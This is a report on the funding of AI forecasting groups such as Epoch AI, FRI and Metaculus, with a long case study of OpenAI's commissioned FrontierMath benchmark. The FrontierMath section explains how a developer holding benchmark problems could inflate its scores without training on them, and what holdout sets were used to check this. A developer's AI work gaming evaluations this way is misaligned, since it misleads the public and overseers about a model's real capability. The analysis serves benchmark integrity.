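# Contract research for AI companies, governments and investors as income for AI forecasting groups

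## AI forecasting groups and who has paid for them

AI forecasting groups are organisations whose main product is data, models or probability estimates about the future of artificial intelligence. Some count chips, data centres and training runs and project the trends forward. Others ask people for the probability that an event will happen by a set date, and score the answers when the date comes. Journalists, officials, investors and AI companies (developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) use the results. Philanthropists have paid for most of this work, but the groups also sell some of it to customers, including AI companies whose progress they measure.

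### Four organisations

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres, tests new models, builds benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing models) and studies AI's effect on the economy. Until early 2025 it worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lets a project operate under its legal status. Since then it has been an independent nonprofit with its own board and 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) said it had 21 staff, had spent $5 million, had raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators, and had taken on 13 commissioned projects and consultations.

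The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is also a 501(c)(3) organisation, according to Charity Navigator's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Its chief scientist and co-founder is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised the word "superforecaster" for someone whose past forecasts on resolved questions were among the most accurate in large tournaments. FRI mostly designs studies. It recruits experts and skilled forecasters, asks both groups the same questions and compares their answers. FRI's *About FRI* also lists conditional policy forecasts, which estimate how much a policy would change a particular risk. In a 2026 post, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, FRI's chief executive argued that prediction markets handle such questions badly. These markets also give traders little reason to bet on distant events or share their reasoning, so FRI often pays experts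 directly.

Metaculus runs a website where anyone can post probabilities on open questions, and it combines them into a running forecast for each question. The site has gathered more than four million predictions. In 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company that can have shareholders and make a profit but has public aims written into its charter. It then committed to developing the forecasting community, informing the decisions of those who serve the public good, and widening public access to forecasts. Organisations can pay it to run a tournament, set up a private copy of the platform or put questions to its most accurate forecasters.

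Good Judgment Inc is a private company, and AI is only one of its subjects. It grew out of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. Five teams entered, and over four years thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on matters such as missile tests and changes of government. Teams that missed set levels of accuracy had to leave. According to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021), only the Good Judgment team of Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania remained after two years. Tetlock and Mellers then founded the company. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* describes it as a "forecasting consulting firm" with a network of nearly 200 superforecasters. The company sells subscriptions, custom forecasts and training.

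A group's legal form is a poor guide to where its money comes from. Epoch is a charity that has sold services to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, while Metaculus is a company that has received more than $11 million in grants from a single donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Tetlock helped found both a charity and a firm based on the same research. Legal form does determine who may take any profit. A charity has no owners to pay, and Epoch puts any profit from clients back into its work, mainly its free public research.

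### Grants, commissions and advice

A grant is money a donor gives for a purpose. The recipient normally owns the results and decides whether to publish them. Earned income is money an organisation receives for a product or service, such as a subscription, a training course or a study. Commissioned research is the kind of earned income closest to a grant. A client sets a question and pays for the answer, and the contract specifies who owns the results and who may publish them. Consulting is confidential advice meant for the client's own use, not as evidence for third parties.

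Ownership depends on whether the money comes from a donor or a client. A donor usually receives no product, but a client is buying something and has to agree with the researchers on what it is. If the client gets the whole result, the researchers may be unable to show it to the public or to the client's competitors. Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that this had lowered confidence in the scores of OpenAI's own models, and he promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of its future benchmarks.

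A contract can also produce both private and public work. Epoch wrote a private report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research, on the agency's strategic questions, and made the underlying data public.

The same organization can be both a donor and a client. In 2025 Coefficient Giving commissioned Metaculus to forecast the budgets of two US research agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and Metaculus published the forecasts that September. FRI, which is funded largely by Coefficient Giving's grants, has also done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grantmaking.

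Funding records don't always clearly separate donations from payment for research. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $80,000 in 2024 and $85,000 in 2025 from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, under donations. Yet Sevilla named the analysis for Sentinel Bio as an example of Epoch's paid service, with a private report for the client. The heading is therefore weak evidence about the terms of the funding. To judge how free the researchers were, a reader needs to know who chose the question and who could stop publication.

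### The philanthropic base

Open Philanthropy made forecasting grants through its AI governance team for several years before it gave forecasting its own programme. *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced the change in February 2024, when the forecasting team had two full-time members. Tereick wrote that the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising and would probably fund many. In a comment on the announcement, a reader, Mo Putera, listed the largest earlier grants, including almost $8 million over two years to a University of Maryland laboratory for two platforms meant to answer policymakers' questions.

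The later awards are on the donor's own grant pages. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $2.75 million to improve its platform, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records $10.08 million for FRI's general support. With Epoch's larger general grants added, the record looks like this:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2021 | Tetlock's planning work for FRI | $275,000 | Tereick, comments |
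| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5.5 million | Tereick, comments |
| June 2022 | Epoch AI | $1.96 million | Epoch AI |
| December 2022 | FRI | $6.3 million over three years | Tereick, comments |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3 million | Tereick, comments |
| April 2023 | Epoch AI | $6.9 million | Epoch AI |
| April 2024 | Epoch AI | $4.1 million | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | Metaculus | $2.75 million | Open Philanthropy |
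| February 2025 | FRI | $10.08 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | $8.5 million | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | Epoch AI |

Epoch has also had general support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the money on Epoch's list of donors.

### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

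Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had supported platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to bring forecasts into high-stakes decisions. Coefficient Giving said it would keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. People were publicly disputing the value of the whole field, including in a 2026 post titled *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*.

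For groups that forecast AI, the closure seems to have changed which budget funds them more than it reduced how much they receive. FRI had already won $1.07 million over two years from outside the forecasting budget for a panel of AI experts, a grant that Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists under risks from advanced AI. Epoch's largest grant came almost seven months after the fund closed. This is weaker evidence, because Eli Lifland, a forecaster who commented on the 2024 announcement, believed even then that grants like Epoch's fell outside the forecasting programme. Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding was also growing, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts it at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026.

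Coefficient Giving no longer has a fund specifically for forecasting. Groups that forecast elections, budgets or wars have more to lose from this than AI forecasting groups, which can still apply for funding. But AI forecasting groups presumably have to show that a forecast does more good than other work on AI risk.

In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents. Metaculus found that its professional forecasters were still ahead in the spring season, but only narrowly (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). A group that hopes to replace grants by selling human forecasts therefore faces a new and probably much cheaper competitor. Epoch's databases and benchmarks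 are less exposed to this competition.

### What a payer can influence

Any payer, whether a client or a donor, can influence research in four ways, none of which requires anyone to falsify a number: the choice of question, the method and wording, publication, and the prospect of repeat business.

Funders can affect what the public learns by choosing which questions get studied. In January 2026 Epoch AI described three studies it was ready to begin once it found a funder, on the cost of running models, the supply of training data and the spread of AI use. If a sponsor funds only one, Epoch can do that study honestly and the public will still know less about the other two subjects. General support leaves such choices to the group, unlike earmarked grants such as the $2.74 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in March 2026 specifically for a public tracker of data centres.

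A forecast depends on who is asked and on what exactly counts as a yes. FRI's chief executive was surprised at how few experts in AI industry and policy expected the transformative effects that leaders of AI companies talk about, and he wants future studies to include more forecasters who do expect them. Either mix of forecasters would be defensible, but the two would probably produce different medians. So a client who proposes panellists, moves a deadline or narrows a definition can change the headline figure even if the calculations stay the same. Clients will often have good reasons for such requests. Epoch worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, to make its estimates of AI's energy demand more accurate, and a client who knows the subject can help with that.

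Commissioned work and consulting differ from ordinary grants most in who controls publication. FRI's chief executive writes that its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and that it has advised senior US national security officials, but that it cannot share many of the details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the advice was good or whether it suited the people who paid for it. Epoch prioritizes projects with public results but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. In June 2025 it was still hesitant to test AI companies' unreleased models because Sevilla feared that confidentiality agreements would keep Epoch from sharing what it learned.

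Even when a contract doesn't mention repeat business, researchers know which clients might pay them again. Grant recipients also know which donors might fund them again, and Metaculus went back to the same donor in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Commissions can come up for renewal more often, however. FRI's 2025 award runs for three years, while Epoch expected each of its three proposed studies to take three months, so a group living on commissions of that length could face renewal twelve times during one such grant. On the other hand, a group with many clients can survive losing one, unlike a group that depends on a single large donor. In his 2024 comment, Lifland favoured pushing forecasting organisations to earn money, as a signal that they provide something of value, though he thought the incentives needed balancing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology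 have all returned to Epoch, which is some evidence that its work is valuable. But a client may return because the last report was accurate or because the client liked its conclusions, and a list of clients doesn't show which.

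## What the groups sell, what it costs and who is willing to pay

AI forecasting groups publish most of their results for free, so clients usually pay to have their own questions answered or to get answers sooner than the public would.

### The products

Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* lists most of what these groups sell. The table adds tournaments, which Metaculus runs.

| Product | What the client gets | What the public gets |
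| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned report | A detailed answer to a question the client chose | The report, or sometimes only the data behind it |
| Benchmark | A test built for the client's purpose | Scores and a few sample problems |
| Model evaluation | An outside account of a model's strengths and weaknesses | The findings, if the client and the group release them |
| Data product | Data on the models, companies or sites the client cares about | Whatever the group adds to its free databases |
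| Retainer | Answers within 24 hours, as often as the contract allows | Nothing directly |
| Briefing | A call or a short summary from an analyst | Nothing directly |
| Tournament | Many people's forecasts on chosen questions | The questions and forecasts, unless the tournament is private |

The public can get almost as much from a commissioned report as the client does. EPRI, the electric power institute, paid for a study of how much electricity AI training will need. Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030*, which projects current trends in computing power, electricity and training data to the end of the decade. Anyone can read both reports, but EPRI and Google DeepMind chose the subjects. Some commissions are much smaller, such as the "data insight" on generations of AI chips that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency bought. A data insight is a short investigation built around a single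 graph.

Benchmarks have to stay partly secret, because a developer could train a model on published problems. For instance, only two of the 50 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath are public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, paid Epoch to start building a benchmark in which models must complete whole software projects instead of fixing single bugs. An evaluation applies tests like these to a particular model. In 2025 xAI and Google DeepMind each commissioned an evaluation of their models' mathematical ability.

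Epoch's data products include data centre monitoring. Epoch already tracks many large sites in a free database, using satellite images and building permits. Clients can pay it to monitor one of those sites more closely or to add monitoring of a site that isn't in the database.

Advice is the most private product these groups sell. An earlier sales page from Epoch AI offered a one-hour call with a senior analyst within four business days. Its sample questions included whether a company's claims about the computing power behind a model were plausible, and what a newly announced cluster of chips meant. With the retainer, the wait is now 24 hours. Epoch AI names Sequoia Capital, Bridgewater Associates and the EU AI Office among its past and present buyers.

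These clients do not necessarily get exclusive use of the analysis they buy. Under Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*, a client may use the material only inside its own business and may not republish it without consent. Epoch keeps ownership and grants only a non-exclusive licence, so it could sell much the same analysis to a competitor if it left out the first client's confidential information. Epoch also tells clients in the terms not to rely on a consultation for any decision, although its sales page offers support "to guide business decision-making". Such disclaimers are common in consulting, but they leave clients with so little recourse that they are mostly paying for Epoch's reputation and speed.

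Tournaments are harder to classify as sales or grants. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus a $532,400 grant for a series comparing language models' forecasts with people's. The grant came through a request for proposals on a subject Open Philanthropy had chosen, so it looks a lot like a commission with public results.

### Prices and Epoch's 2025 accounts

Epoch's policy is to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors' money doesn't subsidise its clients. Selling its work cheaply to a favoured company could also endanger Epoch's tax status as a charity, so its terms describe every payment as fair market value for a service.

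Epoch's spending gives a rough idea of what a project costs. It spent $5 million in 2025, or about $240,000 for each of its 21 full-time staff, including overheads and outside contractors. At that rate, a three-month study that took two of them full-time would cost about $120,000, and a client would pay about $170,000 if Epoch kept 30% of the price as profit. The staffing and margin are guesses, but the result is consistent with the $30,000 threshold below which Epoch may leave an engagement off its public list.

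Forecasting studies have different costs because the forecasters need to be paid. According to Siviq, a website that republishes US charities' tax data, FRI spent about $502,000 on forecasters in 2024, or 22% of its total expenses of $2.29 million. It spent another $53,000 on recruiting participants. A group that sells analysis of its own database doesn't have these expenses, so serving a second client with the same data costs it much less than serving the first.

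Epoch AI raised $10.3 million in 2025, 40% more than the year before, and its spending rose by 70%. The $10.3 million combines money from "donors and collaborators", but Epoch AI's published list of larger donations allows a rough estimate of its income from sales. The seven 2025 gifts with stated amounts add up to $9.96 million, including $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April. The remaining $350,000 or so covers smaller donations, a gift of unstated size from Schmidt Sciences, and any client payments included in the total for that year's 13 paid projects and consultations.

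This estimate could easily be too low. Some of the projects ran across two years, and Epoch may have counted their fees in 2024 or left some of them out of the total. But even three times that amount would have covered only about a fifth of Epoch's spending in 2025, so it relied on donations that year despite a respectable list of clients.

### Gifts and fees on tax returns

US charities file an annual return, Form 990, that separates contributions from "programme service revenue", meaning fees for the work the charity exists to do. This is in principle the best evidence of how much a group sells, but the available returns need careful reading.

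Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* lists $100,000 in programme service revenue and $80,010 in gifts on Epoch's 2024 return. Earned revenue was therefore more than half of the income reported, but the return covers only the new corporation, which had no paid officers and spent $84,231 that year. Epoch's main operation was still under its fiscal sponsor, and Coefficient Giving's $4.1 million grant of April 2024 doesn't appear. The $100,000 probably came from one client, because the return excludes $95,000 when calculating how much of Epoch's support came from the general public, and a charity of this type has to exclude whatever any single customer paid above $5,000. A return for 2025, when Epoch became independent, would give a much better picture of the split between earned income and gifts.

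FRI's tax returns are clearer. It reported no programme service revenue in 2023, according to Intellispect, another site that republishes tax data, and Siviq shows none in 2024 either. Contributions were $225,000 in 2023 and just over $3 million in 2024. FRI had taken in $5.35 million in 2022 and was spending it down, so the rise doesn't mean that a bad year was followed by a good one. This pattern is normal for a group whose donors pay several years at once.

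FRI has nevertheless done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving. Either that work fell outside those two years, or FRI recorded the payment as a contribution. A group that reports no fees on this line may therefore still have done commissioned work.

METR looks similar. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists its 2024 revenue as $13.6 million, with 99.7% from contributions and none from fees. METR is also one of Epoch's clients, so what Epoch earned from METR's software benchmark was very probably money that donors had given to METR. Income like this gives Epoch another decision-maker to deal with, but Epoch still depends on philanthropy. If donors lost interest in AI safety, METR's budget for benchmarks would presumably shrink along with Epoch's grants.

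### Why published forecasts are hard to sell

A published forecast is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and the publisher can't exclude people who haven't paid. Each user does best by waiting for someone else to fund it, so users can collectively offer far less than the forecast is worth to them.

Far more people use Epoch's work than pay for it. In 2025, Epoch had 987,000 active website users and 13 paid engagements. The KIRA Center, a policy group, relied heavily on Epoch's free database of chip clusters for a report on Germany's computing strategy, and that report informed talks with senior German policymakers. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Epoch, often used numbers from Epoch's free reports when it updated its view of when advanced AI might arrive.

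AI forecasting groups tend to publish their general findings for free and charge for what only one client needs. Putting the forecasts behind a paywall would defeat much of their purpose, because journalists couldn't check them and officials couldn't cite them freely. But an investor may want to know within a day what a new model means for a company whose shares it holds. That answer is easy to sell because it is worth little to most other people and will be out of date in a week.

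Clients sometimes pay for research that anyone can use. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch to co-write "Rosetta Stone", a paper on comparing models tested on different benchmarks by putting their scores on a common scale. Google DeepMind now uses the method to study its unreleased models. Epoch used the same method to build a free public index, which combines at least four benchmark scores for each model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for his own forecasting model. A company has little reason to object to publication when, like Google DeepMind in this case, it can benefit from a method without keeping it secret. It would have more reason to object if the finding were about a competitor or about its own weak points.

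### How much paid work it takes to fund free research

Epoch uses profits from paid work to fund free research, a practice called cross-subsidy. Whether this can replace grants depends on the profit margin and on how much of the paid work a group can publish.

Let *S* be a group's yearly sales and *m* its margin, the share of sales left after paying for the client work. Let *q* be the share of the client work that the group can publish. The profit, *Sm*, goes to free research. The other *S*(1 − *m*) pays for the client work, and the public gets to read a share *q* of it. Adding the two gives

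public research funded = *S*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*).

Suppose a group wants to fund $4 million of public research a year. The inputs below are illustrative and not any group's real margins.

| Margin | Share of paid work published | Public research per $1 of sales | Sales needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | None | $0.30 | $13.3 million |
| 30% | Half | $0.65 | $6.2 million |
| 30% | All | $1.00 | $4.0 million |
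| 10% | Half | $0.55 | $7.3 million |
| 0% | Half | $0.50 | $8.0 million |

At a 30% margin, a group that can publish half its paid work needs less than half the sales of one that can publish none. If it gave up its whole profit in exchange for the right to publish, it would still need only $8 million of sales, compared with $13.3 million for the group that can publish none. This matters in negotiation because a client may well want a discount if its competitors will be able to read the result.

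At Epoch's 2025 cost of about $240,000 per employee, the group that publishes none of its client work would need about 39 people answering clients' questions to support 17 on public research. If half the client work were published, about 18 people would serve clients and 8 would work on the group's own questions.

The formula gives a published commission the same value as research the group would have chosen for itself. This favors paid work, though it will sometimes be right, as with the benchmark comparison method. If a published commission is worth only half as much on average, the sales needed in the table's second row rise from $6.2 million to $8.4 million.

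Epoch is far from any of these figures. If its 2025 sales really were about $350,000, a 30% margin with half the work published would give about $230,000 of public research, roughly the cost of one employee. To replace its donations, Epoch would have to become a different kind of organisation, probably one with a sales staff.

### Does willingness to pay show that forecasts are useful?

Commenters on Tereick's 2024 announcement of the new forecasting programme on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argued about why so few people buy forecasts if forecasts help with decisions. One, SuperDuperForecasting, asked whether FRI had any paying commercial clients and how much Metaculus earned from clients as opposed to grants. FRI's tax returns for 2023 and 2024 show whether FRI had such clients, at least as far as reported fees go.

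Will Aldred, who worked for Metaculus, didn't see why such groups should want commercial clients, except possibly AI companies. He saw no obvious connection between selling forecasts to ordinary businesses and the groups' aim of reducing catastrophic risks. Another commenter, MWStory, replied that sales were the best available test of whether the forecasts were any good. MWStory argued that thousands of organisations depend for their survival on knowing what will happen next, so some of them should be willing to pay for good forecasts.

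Michael Dickens thought that selling forecasts to companies would be good evidence that the forecasts were useful, but that failing to sell them would be only weak evidence that they weren't, because executives have little incentive to buy them. For example, an executive who owns a thousandth of a company's shares would gain $10,000 from ordering a forecast that added $10 million to the company's value, but could lose their job if the forecast showed that a favourite plan was a mistake.

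MWStory objected that if this explanation were right, owners would be buying, because an owner keeps the whole gain and has no boss to embarrass, but they weren't. I think this is a good objection to treating executives' incentives as the complete explanation, although owners can dislike bad news too.

Epoch's client list fits Dickens's account fairly well. Bridgewater and Sequoia are investment firms, which profit more directly than most companies from being right about the future. But two firms are a small sample, and they bought analysis of AI trends rather than probabilities from a panel of forecasters.

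Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that even a small improvement on experts' forecasts should be worth billions of dollars to the financial industry alone. MaxRa suggested several reasons the market might still be small. Firms such as Jane Street and perhaps Bridgewater may train their own staff to forecast, and people in power may not want outsiders contradicting them. SuperDuperForecasting argued that the product often isn't very useful. A client who hears that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years still doesn't know what his departure would mean for Ukraine. If that is the problem, groups can fix part of it by selling explanations along with the numbers, as Epoch does with its briefings.

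Tereick conceded that forecasting by human judgement had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. He said his team would be far more likely than grantmakers in other areas to ask applicants why their project wasn't a business. But he said the industry's small size didn't prove the work worthless. Forecasting with statistical models is already a large business in finance and marketing, and judgement-based forecasting might be harder to get right. Anyone who paid to work out how to do it well would also be helping their competitors. He also confirmed that Open Philanthropy had made some of its forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions. To that extent Open Philanthropy was a customer, and its grants were a sign of willingness to pay.

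*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* made the argument again in 2026. Its writer, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He argued that if forecasts were really useful, most of that money would have gone to teams answering important questions, but it went to platforms and tools instead. He could name charities that had saved lives or freed hens from cages, but no forecast that had demonstrably improved a decision.

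Spending is not a reliable measure of usefulness. The same post estimates that trading on prediction markets comes to something like $500 billion a year, but says that it "just isn't very useful" because so much of it concerns basketball players and the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes.

FRI's chief executive replied that the fair comparison was with free public measurement, such as the statistics site Our World in Data, or with think tanks. Nobody expects those to support themselves through sales, and their benefits are spread too widely to trace easily. He cited FRI's tournament on existential risks, whose forecasters expected AI models to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years. Coefficient Giving told FRI that this had played a part in its decision to fund better benchmarks. Governments and philanthropists were spending billions on AI policy, and he thought it reasonable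 to spend a very small fraction of that on clearer forecasts. This shows only that the benefits could be large, and he himself said that most attempts to evaluate such research had disappointed him.

The public-good reply is convincing for databases and published forecasts, which might earn almost nothing even if they are very useful. It is much weaker for private forecasts, because a client can keep those to itself and has no free version to wait for. If a group tries for years to sell private forecasts and fails, that is some evidence that they have little value to clients, even allowing for executives who are too timid to buy them.

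Some groups sell forecasts. The post had listed the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting as having received millions in funding. The centre's representative replied that it hadn't, and that it earned most of its money from projects for organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. It had worked with AI companies and was advising a British minister's team. The post's author accepted the correction. One commenter suggested that helping AI companies was probably harmful on balance. The representative compared the work to testing models for dangerous behaviour and said he couldn't go into specifics. The companies' payments show that they found the forecasts useful, but not whether the work benefits anyone else.

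## Work paid for by AI companies

At least four AI companies have paid Epoch AI for work. Epoch lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, which bought a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath is the best documented, because Epoch had to explain the terms after a public dispute in January 2025.

### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

By 2024 the best models did so well on the usual mathematics tests that their scores barely differed, and Epoch wanted a much harder test. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise.

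Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms on which OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or solutions to anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

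Epoch had the right to publish its test results, even if OpenAI's models did badly. But it couldn't give other companies the same access or tell readers who owned the test.

More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath. Its easiest problems were at the level of hard undergraduate work or mathematical olympiads, and its hardest resembled early PhD research questions. When Epoch released the benchmark on 7 November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. The Fields medalist Terence Tao thought AI might need several years to solve the hardest problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company but hadn't received it by the release, so the paper didn't name its sponsor.

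On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2% of the problems. Epoch, which had received permission by then, added this sentence to the fifth version of its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers couldn't tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems and had the answers. Many of the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's role when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it the next month. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

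### What the contract stopped Epoch from saying

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, gave its first explanation. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. He also said Epoch should have pushed harder for the freedom to tell people, especially the mathematicians.

Within days, Epoch published a clarification saying that the restriction was narrower and that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu had said that Epoch told some contributors this, but not systematically and without naming OpenAI. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked, according to Epoch AI's account of its mission.

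These statements can all be true. OpenAI controlled when its name became public, but Epoch could have told every contributor from the start that some AI company was paying. A mathematician who knew this could have asked who would see the answers, or declined to take part. Besiroglu's statement suggests that Epoch couldn't have fully answered that question, and the clarification doesn't address this.

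A better contract would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Epoch could have warned the contributors under the contract it had, but didn't because nobody had made this a routine step. It did need OpenAI's consent to tell the public. For six weeks, journalists and researchers used the benchmark without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it would rank, had paid for it. They found out on the day OpenAI announced a record score.

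### Whether access inflated OpenAI's scores

OpenAI and Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the problems. The EA Forum user bruce, who collected the various statements, also quoted an OpenAI researcher who wrote that OpenAI hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 "at all". According to the researcher, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce.

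bruce asked whether Epoch expected OpenAI to keep its promise only in a technical sense or in a broader one. A company can gain from a benchmark without training on it. It can run the test on many small models, see which changes to the training method raise the score, and keep those changes. None of the problems would appear in the training data, but the company would still have a guide that its competitors lacked. A written promise would have been easier to enforce than a verbal one, though outsiders would have had just as much trouble checking whether OpenAI kept it.

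Some people thought critics were overreacting. Rute (2025), an AI researcher writing in a forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean, expected the results to more or less hold up, though he wondered whether the FrontierMath team would ever fully recover. He pointed out that people had trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train directly on other mathematics tests, and he didn't see why early access to this one should change that. But most of the tests he named were public, so every company had the same opportunity to cheat on them, whereas only OpenAI had the answers to FrontierMath.

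A holdout set, meaning problems or answers kept from the developer, allows a better check than a promise. Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that FrontierMath already had one. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then said that Epoch was still developing it. He believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The planned set had 50 problems, which OpenAI would own and be able to read, but OpenAI would not have the solutions.

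Epoch withheld more in Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each typically doing a few weeks of research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. OpenAI received 28 of the 48 non-public problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 completely. Withholding the problems is a stronger safeguard than withholding only the solutions, because a company that has a problem's text can pay a mathematician to solve it. The safeguard is still imperfect because testing a model on its developer's servers requires sending the problems there.

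Epoch AI has published separate results on the two groups of problems for three OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
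| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on those whose solutions it doesn't have. If OpenAI had trained the models on the solutions, they should have done better on the first group. GPT-5.4 Pro failed three quarters of that group, which is hard to explain if it had memorised the answers.

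The Tiers 1–3 result is in the opposite direction, but Epoch found that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test could easily miss a small advantage, because OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in these tiers, which leaves 53 for comparison. With groups of that size, the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to be significant in a standard test.

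Another weakness of the Tier 4 comparison is that the problems Epoch withheld may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access. Epoch could check this by reporting the same split for other companies' models. If a model from Anthropic or Google also did much better on the withheld problems, their lower difficulty would explain most of the gap. The results also concern models later than o3, so they don't settle how OpenAI got o3's 25.2%.

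### The 2026 audit and the end of Tier 4

Many of FrontierMath's answers were also wrong. OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. OpenAI paid for this audit, according to Epoch's list of clients.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI added a warning to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch thought most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

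If a third of the original answers were wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 was much closer to the highest achievable score than it looked. The errors probably distorted the public's view of AI progress more than OpenAI's early access did, and the distortion lasted about 18 months. Outside mathematicians had little chance to find the errors sooner because OpenAI owned the problems and Epoch needed its permission to share them.

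An audit that a developer starts and pays for could favour that developer even if every correction is right. A company can most easily find errors where its own model disagrees with the answer key. Fixing them raises the model's score, while errors the model shares with the key go unnoticed. Something similar happened on a small scale in January 2026, when Epoch found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and gave several OpenAI models credit for answers it had marked wrong. The full audit was less vulnerable to this bias because Epoch also used a competitor's model and had people check the results.

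The scores after the audit don't suggest any favouritism towards OpenAI, which paid for the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the corrected Tier 4, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

OpenAI retook the lead in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. The highest score had been about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Epoch had written on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

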